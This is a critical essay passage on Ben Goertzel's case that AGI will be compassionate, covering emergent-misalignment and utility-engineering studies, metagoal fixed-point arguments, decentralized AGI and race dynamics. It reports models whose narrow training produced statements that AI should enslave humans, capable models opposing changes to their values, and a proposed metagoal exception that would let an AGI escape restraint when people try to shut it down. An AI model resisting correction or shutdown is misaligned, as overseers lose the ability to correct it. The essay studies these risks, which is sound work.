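Goertzel also finds evidence in large language models. Developers can meaningfully change a model's behaviour through training, which he takes as a hint that they can teach values even to fairly limited systems. He also argues from these models that intelligence and values are intertwined. The two claims are in tension. If developers can train the same model to be kind or cruel without changing its abilities much, that is what the orthogonality thesis predicts.

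Jan Betley and colleagues did something close to this in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant answers a request for code with code that has security holes and doesn't warn the user. On eight selected questions unrelated to programming, the trained model gave malicious or otherwise misaligned answers about 20% of the time, including statements that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave none. The researchers also trained a model on insecure code that users had requested for a computer security class, and it did not turn malicious, so the apparent intention behind the code mattered more than the code itself. In an extended version published in *Nature* in January 2026, the rate was about 50% for GPT-4.1, a more capable model.

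Goertzel could find some support for his optimism in this experiment. If a model's bad traits are linked, its good traits may be too, so developers might only need to teach kindness in some situations for it to spread to others. But the experiment also shows how easily narrow training can make a model that seemed well behaved act badly.

In *What about the experimental result suggesting good behaviors correlate?*, Yudkowsky and Soares respond to the hopeful reading of that result. They compare a model's good behaviour to a mask and ask what drives the machinery that chooses the mask. ChatGPT will say that nobody should encourage a psychotic person's delusions, but it has then encouraged them. So a model may understand goodness well without that understanding controlling what it does.

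*Utility Engineering* (2025), by Mantas Mazeika and colleagues, tried to measure models' values. The researchers repeatedly asked models which of two outcomes they preferred, from a set of 500, and fitted a mathematical function to the answers. Larger models had more consistent preferences, which supports Goertzel's view that values and intelligence are linked. But no developer would have chosen some of those preferences. For example, GPT-4o's answers implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. More capable models were also more opposed to having their values changed. The researchers were able, however, to retrain a model so that its preferences were closer to those of a simulated citizens' assembly. These findings all come from forced choices between short descriptions, and a model might not act on the preferences it states.

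Goertzel's own approach had produced little evidence by the time of the 2026 debate. He told Shapira that his team was experimenting with OmegaClaw, an agent that adds symbolic memory to a language model. It would try to do what its user wanted, but misunderstand completely and do the wrong thing. The team had not yet added the goal system that gives compassion a high priority, so these experiments had not tested it.

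An AI might be safe without having human values. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* compares such an AI to image-recognition software, which can make mistakes no human would make and still be reliable enough to use. Alien drives could likewise produce acceptable behaviour in more powerful systems. The same essay nevertheless calls it "extremely dangerous" to rely on such drives to keep a smarter-than-human AI from seeking power over people. Unlike a mislabelled photograph, a single mistake by such an AI could be catastrophic.

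### Abundance and cooperation

Goertzel also thinks abundance would favour kindness. In his April 2023 post *Robust Cognitive Strategies for Resource-Rich Minds*, he recalls living in poor urban neighbourhoods where theft was common and then moving to Rockville, Maryland, where he left his door unlocked for nine years. He argues that people who fear a murderous AI make a similar mistake to a newcomer who keeps locking the door, because they assume machines will fight over resources as animals did, even though a superintelligence would have far more of everything.

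Abundance would also change how a mind thinks. People forget most of the experiences behind their beliefs, which makes the beliefs hard to revise. A mind with ample memory could keep the evidence and change its opinion more easily. It could assign one part of itself to watch the rest. Before a major change, it could consult slightly different copies of itself or stored earlier versions. To help someone, it could build a detailed model of that person and, with their consent, run simulations to learn what would be good for them.

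A detailed model of a person is just as useful to someone who wants to manipulate them. Goertzel acknowledges that these methods wouldn't help "a mind without a basic orientation toward compassion", but he expects them to make a mind more robustly compassionate, at least if compassion was central to it from the start. Abundance would therefore strengthen good values that a mind already had.

Whether resources feel abundant also depends on what a mind wants. Goertzel notes that a machine able to print any household object would satisfy most people, but not a mathematician who wanted an ever more powerful computer. A mind that always seeks to grow may be more like the mathematician. Having plenty also doesn't always make people considerate. Goertzel mentions that in some affluent parts of the United States, bored teenagers might send an unlocked bicycle into a ditch.

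Goertzel argues that agents who cooperate and share ideas can solve more hard problems than agents who compete and keep secrets. He told Shapira that superintelligences might therefore join into a well-coordinated mindplex. He titled another post, from July 2023, *Why the Good Guys Will Usually Win*. Even if that is true, it offers limited reassurance, because a single defeat could be permanent.

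Beren Millidge described a darker possibility in a December 2025 talk, recorded in *Transcript of Beren Millidge's Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop*. AIs can copy themselves quickly, so they might compete so hard that any AI that spent resources on kindness would lose to one that didn't. Millidge then questioned whether such competition destroys all values. Goertzel considers intense competition between powerful AGIs unlikely, but in 2015 he thought that if it happened, the winners would be those most willing to create powerful successors unlike themselves. Selection for that willingness would not itself favor AGIs that are kind to humans.

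Even if the machines cooperate with each other, they might leave humans out. Human cooperation has produced cities, medicine and world trade, but it has also destroyed most of the orangutans' forests. People don't trade with orangutans because orangutans can't negotiate and have little that people want. Humans could at least talk to a superintelligence and might bargain with it while it was still weak. But once it could do every job better and more cheaply, efficiency alone would give it little reason to keep them as partners.

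The computer scientist Benjamin Kuipers, in *Trust and Cooperation* (2022), sees ethics as cultural knowledge that evolved because it encourages people to promote their society's welfare, and thereby their own. On this account, a society of machines could well develop its own ethics, but whether that ethics protected humans would depend on whether the machines regarded them as members. Goertzel grants that cooperation can serve bad ends, telling Shapira that there could be "a malevolent mindplex also".

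### If the first AGI doesn't care

In 2026, Goertzel said that a superintelligence might well converge on compassion "even if it starts off kind of nasty". He had tried to convince himself of this but had not "quite managed to yet". He believed he had a reasonably rigorous argument that a compassionate AGI with the right architecture would probably stay compassionate, but he didn't have even a "rigorous just-so story" for one that started out malevolent. This is a significant admission from an optimist, because if intelligence reliably led to compassion, an AGI's starting point would hardly matter.

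Yudkowsky and Soares are mainly worried about an AI that is indifferent to people, and Goertzel has no convincing argument about that case either. Shapira asked him to imagine a laboratory with no selfish motives that pushed an AI to superintelligence without giving it any particular values. Goertzel said he would not be very happy about this and had no strong estimate of what would happen. He would much rather build in compassion from the beginning, and he saw no reason for humanity to do otherwise.

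## Whether good goals would last, and who should build AGI

Goertzel has no argument that an uncaring AGI would learn to care, so he needs an AGI that starts out compassionate and stays that way while it rewrites its own software. In *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution* (2024), he looks for a way to make this likely.

Goertzel expects that engineers could not make an AI's good goals permanent once it reaches human level, whether they locked part of its code, built guardrails into its motivation, or had other AIs watch it. The parts that can learn would find ways around the fixed parts, and the system might persuade or bribe someone to remove the lock. AI watchers would help only if their own motives were good. Human values are also ambiguous and keep changing, so an exact copy of one group's values might not be consistent.

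Goertzel would instead give the system a metagoal, a goal about how its other goals may change, as part of how it reasons and understands itself. But a mind clever enough to get around a lock on its goals might also get around a metagoal, and he lists this among the ways his scheme could fail. The scheme is an improvement only if a mind is less inclined to work around something it wants than a restriction its makers imposed.

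### Stable goals and slowly changing goals

Goertzel describes two kinds of metagoal. One, "goal stability", requires each change to the system's goals to be smaller than the previous one by some fixed factor. Suppose the first change moves a goal by 0.02 on some scale, and each later change is at most 0.8 times the one before. The changes can then never total more than 0.1. In practice, Goertzel expects the goals to keep fluctuating slightly because random events would keep nudging them.

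Under "moderated goal evolution", a system's goals can keep changing forever, but only at a limited rate. This suits a mind that has to live in a changing world, but small changes can still add up to a large one. A system allowed to lower the importance of compassion by 0.01 a month could take it from 0.9 to 0.1 in under seven years. Goertzel accepts that the basic goals of such a system "may evolve radically and unpredictably over time".

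### What the mathematics secures

The argument relies on fixed-point theorems. A fixed point is a state that a process leaves unchanged, and the simplest of the theorems applies to any process that meets this condition:

d(F(x), F(y)) ≤ c·d(x, y), with c < 1

Here x and y are two possible starting states of the AI system, including its goals and memory, or two probability distributions over such states. F describes how the system develops by taking the distribution for one time interval and returning the distribution for the next. The distance between two states is d. The condition means that F brings any two starting states closer together by at least the factor c, so every start leads to the same fixed point. Because both the system and its surroundings are partly random, Goertzel argues only that the condition holds on average.

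As an illustration (the numbers are not Goertzel's), let w be the weight that a system gives to compassion, from 0 to 1. Compare two rules for how w changes:

- Rule A: F(w) = 0.8w + 0.18
- Rule B: F(w) = 0.8w + 0.02

| Step | Rule A, starting at 0.5 | Rule B, starting at 0.5 | Rule B, starting at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.36 | 0.61 |
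| 10 | 0.86 | 0.14 | 0.19 |
| In the long run | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Both rules satisfy the condition with c = 0.8 and produce a stable system. The system becomes compassionate under Rule A but nearly indifferent under Rule B, even if it started out very compassionate. The theorem guarantees that the system settles, but where it settles depends on F.

This is a problem for Goertzel, who holds that an AGI's starting values matter a great deal. If the condition held for all possible states, those values would make no difference in the end. An AGI that started out cruel would become kind under Rule A, which he has been unable to establish.

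The step from the metagoal to the theorem also has a gap, because the metagoal makes each system's own changes shrink, but the theorem requires different systems to become more alike. For example, two AGIs might give compassion weights of 0.9 and 0.1. The first raises its weight by 0.01, then 0.005, then 0.0025, and so on, halving each time, and the second lowers its weight by the same amounts. Both obey the metagoal, yet their weights approach 0.92 and 0.08, which are further apart than where they began. This outcome fits Goertzel's wider view better than the theorem does, because each system stays close to where it started.

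In the 2026 debate, Goertzel described the matter differently, telling Shapira that developers should build an AGI inside the "attractor basin" of compassionate systems. A basin of attraction is the set of starting points from which a process ends up in the same place. With two basins, a system that starts with w above 0.5 might rise toward 0.9, while one that starts below 0.5 might fall toward 0.1. Starting values would then matter, as Goertzel says, but a process with two such endpoints can't meet the contraction condition everywhere. The 2024 paper lists multiple attractors as one way its argument could fail. Developers would also need to know where the boundary between the basins is, and whether a rare shock could push the system across it.

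Another weakness is the distance measure, d. If d misses something important, a system may look stable while its goals drift. For example, an AGI could keep "compassion" at the top of its list and slowly change what it counts as compassionate. The most flexible version of the scheme even lets the system revise d itself, as long as it does so gradually.

Goertzel also applies Schauder's theorem to moderated goal evolution. The theorem guarantees at least one fixed point, even if different starting points don't converge, as long as small changes in the system have small effects and its possible states form a suitably limited set. It gives no method for finding that point, so the AGI would have to search for it by simulating altered versions of itself. Goertzel expects a useful side effect, because relying on this search gives the AGI a reason to stay simple enough to understand itself.

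Goertzel thinks real systems will probably mix these approaches, and he suggests a hybrid metagoal. If the system's survival or growth seemed impossible under either kind of restraint, it could drop both and try "more adventurous self-modification". People trying to shut down a misbehaving AGI would threaten its survival, so this exception could release it from restraint when they most needed it restrained.

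### Proofs, experiments and the first AGIs

Goertzel calls the mathematics semi-formal because he sketches the proofs without completing them. He is trying to improve the odds of a good outcome and doesn't think anyone can guarantee how an AGI will behave.

A more ambitious proposal, *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple and colleagues, would combine a mathematical model of the world, a precise statement of what counts as safe, and a program that proves an AI meets this standard within the model. Goertzel responded in May 2024 with a post titled *Provably Safe AGI is Potentially a Very Dangerous Concept*. He had doubted such proofs for years. *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness* (Goertzel and Pitt, 2012) points out that a proof would require a formal definition of friendliness and probably a formal description of the physical environment. Supporters of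 proof can reply that a complex system is very unlikely to be safe by accident. The two sides agree on part of the difficulty. Goertzel told Shapira that the bottleneck is formalizing the relevant parts of the human world, and that trying to do so would be a very interesting research programme.

By 2026, Goertzel's argument that a compassionate AGI would stay compassionate worked only for very capable systems, and he had not managed to prove it for one that had just reached human level. A superintelligence could simulate the consequences of a change to its own code before making it, but a weaker system has much more trouble modelling itself and its surroundings. The argument therefore covers only systems that have already come through the early stage safely, whereas Shapira worried that the first versions, while still unstable, might settle on something horrible for humans.

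The experimental agent OmegaClaw gives a limited preview of that early stage. Its basic loop takes about two hundred lines of MeTTa, a programming language that Goertzel's team designed for self-modification, and the agent can rewrite its own code during a conversation. In *Wild Times in the AGI Lab*, Goertzel recounts a dialogue with it about honesty, deception and self-delusion.

Besides misunderstanding its users, OmegaClaw sometimes changed its own code so badly that it stopped working, so the team had it test changes on a clone first. This is a sensible precaution against crashes, but a clone that ran perfectly and had slightly worse values could pass this test. Goertzel said the system was too weak to be dangerous except by helping people do foolish things. He expected to add its compassionate goal system by the end of the summer and to start studying how alignment works in practice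 in the autumn.

### Between AGI and superintelligence

Goertzel thinks the most dangerous period would be between the first human-level AGI and the first superintelligence. AGIs would then be powerful but still weak enough for people to try to use them for their own ends. He fears that Trump, Xi and Putin might each control an early AGI and use it against the others.

In his reply to Yudkowsky and Soares, Goertzel also warns that if automation destroys jobs faster than new ones appear, countries too poor to pay a universal basic income will face mass displacement. He expects terrorism and fascist crackdowns to follow. An AGI developed in such a world would learn from it, and its owners might use it for surveillance or war.

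This undermines the comparison with raising a child. Even if Goertzel's team knew how to raise a compassionate AGI, they would need time and a fairly peaceful setting. In 2012 he and Pitt recommended that the early stages of self-improvement happen slowly, with many humans closely involved. They also considered an "AGI Nanny", a system of at least human intelligence that would police the world and hold back more advanced AI until people were ready for it. They saw no reason in principle why this couldn't work, but they had no good answer to how such a system could come to power ethically.

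### Open and decentralized AGI

Goertzel proposes decentralized AGI as a remedy for concentrated power. It would run on many machines and have no single owner, and he wants people to develop it as they developed Linux and the internet. In his 2025 reply he calls this approach "technically safer" as well as fairer, because a system that thousands or millions of people shape and govern is less likely to end up with one group's narrow goals. Outsiders can also inspect open code and find its faults.

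OpenAI is Goertzel's main example of what to avoid. In *OpenBGI is Building its Initial Network*, a post from spring 2026, he describes OpenAI as a commercial company attached to a nonprofit with "no money and no teeth". In his own venture, OpenBGI, the nonprofit half would permanently govern the mission and the open-source code. He includes himself among the people who shouldn't be trusted with sole control of the first AGI.

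Permanent governance would make OpenBGI harder for investors to capture, but it would bind only the organisation. Anyone could download the code, remove the compassionate goals and run the result on their own machines. Goertzel and Pitt acknowledged in 2012 that terrorists might do this. They took some comfort in the fact that terrorist groups rarely have the skills to turn public knowledge of advanced technology into working systems. But an AGI could supply those skills, so terrorists' lack of them would no longer offer protection as the danger grew.

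A closed project isn't safe either. Its leaders may become corrupt, a government may seize it, or a member may defect with its secrets. The choice is partly between many people who could each misuse AGI and a few who could use it to dominate everyone else. Goertzel is more worried about the few. That is reasonable if defenders can usually stop a lone attacker, but not if a single attacker can release something nobody can stop.

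The majority in a population of AGIs might also correct any member that went wrong. But Goertzel and Pitt warned that this would fail if one AGI suddenly became much more intelligent than the rest. Another difficulty is that Goertzel's own paper rejects schemes in which several AIs watch one another, because the watchers need good motives. The people and machines in a decentralized network need good motives too, because decentralization can stop one bad actor from controlling everything but can't give the network good values.

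### The case for speed

In *A Beneficial AGI Manifesto*, published in November 2023, Goertzel says he is working to bring about beneficial AGI "sooner rather than later" and that his readers probably should be too. One of his reasons is that a world without AGI would also be dangerous, since nobody knows what weapons scientists might develop by 2040 with the help of ordinary AI.

Another reason is that AGI could save lives. In 2010 Goertzel wrote that anyone who avoids creating beneficial AGI because of speculative concerns is "killing my grandma", since advanced AGI could cure diseases and greatly extend life. A rough calculation shows the limits of this argument. About 60 million people die each year, out of about 8.2 billion. Even if AGI would end all death on the day it arrived, delaying it by a year would prevent more deaths than it caused if the delay lowered the chance of human extinction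 by about three-quarters of a percentage point. Taken literally, Goertzel's joking estimate of a π percent chance of extinction is equivalent to about 260 million deaths, or more than four years of deaths at the current rate.

The argument for haste is therefore strong only if waiting would do little to reduce the risk, as Goertzel believes. He and Pitt argued in 2012 that governments couldn't enforce a ban, because no clear test separates ordinary AI from steps toward AGI and a secret project is harder to detect than a nuclear test. A failed ban might leave AGI to the least scrupulous countries. They also argued that an early start would be safer, because slow computers would limit the pace of progress and give ethical theory time to keep up. This second argument mostly no longer holds, because companies have since built enormous data centres and Goertzel himself expects a human-level AGI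 to get far more out of existing hardware than today's software does.

In July 2026, employees of AI companies, about 1,337 of them according to Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, asked the US government to help them pace AI progress. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, opposes a general pause, but in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) he proposed waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one. That would fall within the period Goertzel fears most. Goertzel also wants early AGIs to upgrade themselves more slowly than they could, so he has reason to welcome such a wait if rival states would also comply.

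In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, Bengio accepts that humanity could benefit immensely if people solved the problems of controlling AI and coordinating with one another. But he sees a race toward machines smarter than humans "without a reliable method" for making their goals compatible with ours. In *An audacious singularity analogy*, written after he attended Goertzel's summit on beneficial AGI, David Wood (2025) calls this a "suicide race". Wood answers the argument about lost lives by proposing advanced AI without autonomy or a will of its own, which he thinks could still deliver treatments for ageing quickly. He hopes such systems will displace dangerous ones as cheap clean energy displaces coal. Wood considers some of the technology around Hyperon potentially safer, but Goertzel wants an AGI with motivation at its core, which is dangerous by Wood's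 standard.

Goertzel's willingness to speed up everyone's work on AGI also depends on his belief that he will finish first. Suppose his team needs four years and a big company needs five. If both took half as long, he would still finish first, but his lead would shrink from a year to six months, leaving less time for the careful experiments he says the first AGIs will require.

### If language models get there first

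Goertzel thinks Hyperon is more likely than a language model to become a beneficial AGI. Hyperon stores knowledge in a form it can inspect, and is meant to have explicit goals and a model of itself. These features could make it easier to see why the system did something, but they don't ensure that it will pursue the goals its developers wrote down. Goertzel and Pitt acknowledged this limitation of explicit goal systems in general.

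In the 2026 debate he called language models "derivative" and said they recombine what developers fed into them "in a shallow way". Two later proofs make this hard to defend. In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central open problem about how well computers can approximate the answers to difficult optimization tasks. According to Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026), the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the problem for years, said the proof introduces a completely new construction. The same month, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, which had been open since 1991.

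Goertzel can fairly reply that the leading systems are no longer just language models. He told Shapira that success in mathematics comes from combining a model with other software, such as a program that checks proofs, which resembles his own view that a language model should be one component of an AGI. He also thinks these systems still can't keep learning from experience as a brain does. But the big companies are producing the results. In his spring post he wrote that gains from computing power had flattened, and that ten times as much training compute gave only about a twofold improvement on benchmarks. In November 2026 the evaluator METR reported, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, that the length of the tasks, mostly in software, that AI can complete was doubling about every 3.6 months. Better methods may explain much of this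 progress, so Goertzel could be right about compute and the big companies could still build AGI before he does.

Goertzel doesn't plan to outspend OpenAI or Anthropic. He hopes that volunteers will contribute code and that Hyperon will run partly on ordinary people's phones and laptops. In spring 2026 he thought human-level AGI might be only 12 to 18 months away, but was still recruiting the organisation that would deploy it. If Hyperon's open code produced a breakthrough, the companies with the largest data centres could copy it and run it on far more hardware.

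His project also depends on language models, the technology he hopes to overtake. OmegaClaw gets much of its ability from existing models. Goertzel reports in *Seeding RSI Toward ASI* that many people at his 2026 AGI conference were asking teams of AI agents to build an AGI from published papers, including his own. Hyperon might therefore reach human level because language models wrote much of its code. Its builders would then have to trust those models or check their work.

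If a company's language-model system became the first AGI, most of Goertzel's conditions for a good outcome would be missing. One company would own it, commercial competition would have shaped it, and compassion might not be among its central goals. He could still hope that the company's safety training had worked, since he believes training can teach values even to limited systems. But he would be relying on companies he distrusts and an architecture he considers inferior. He would also have a reason to oppose speeding everyone up, because that would bring forward an AGI he did not want.
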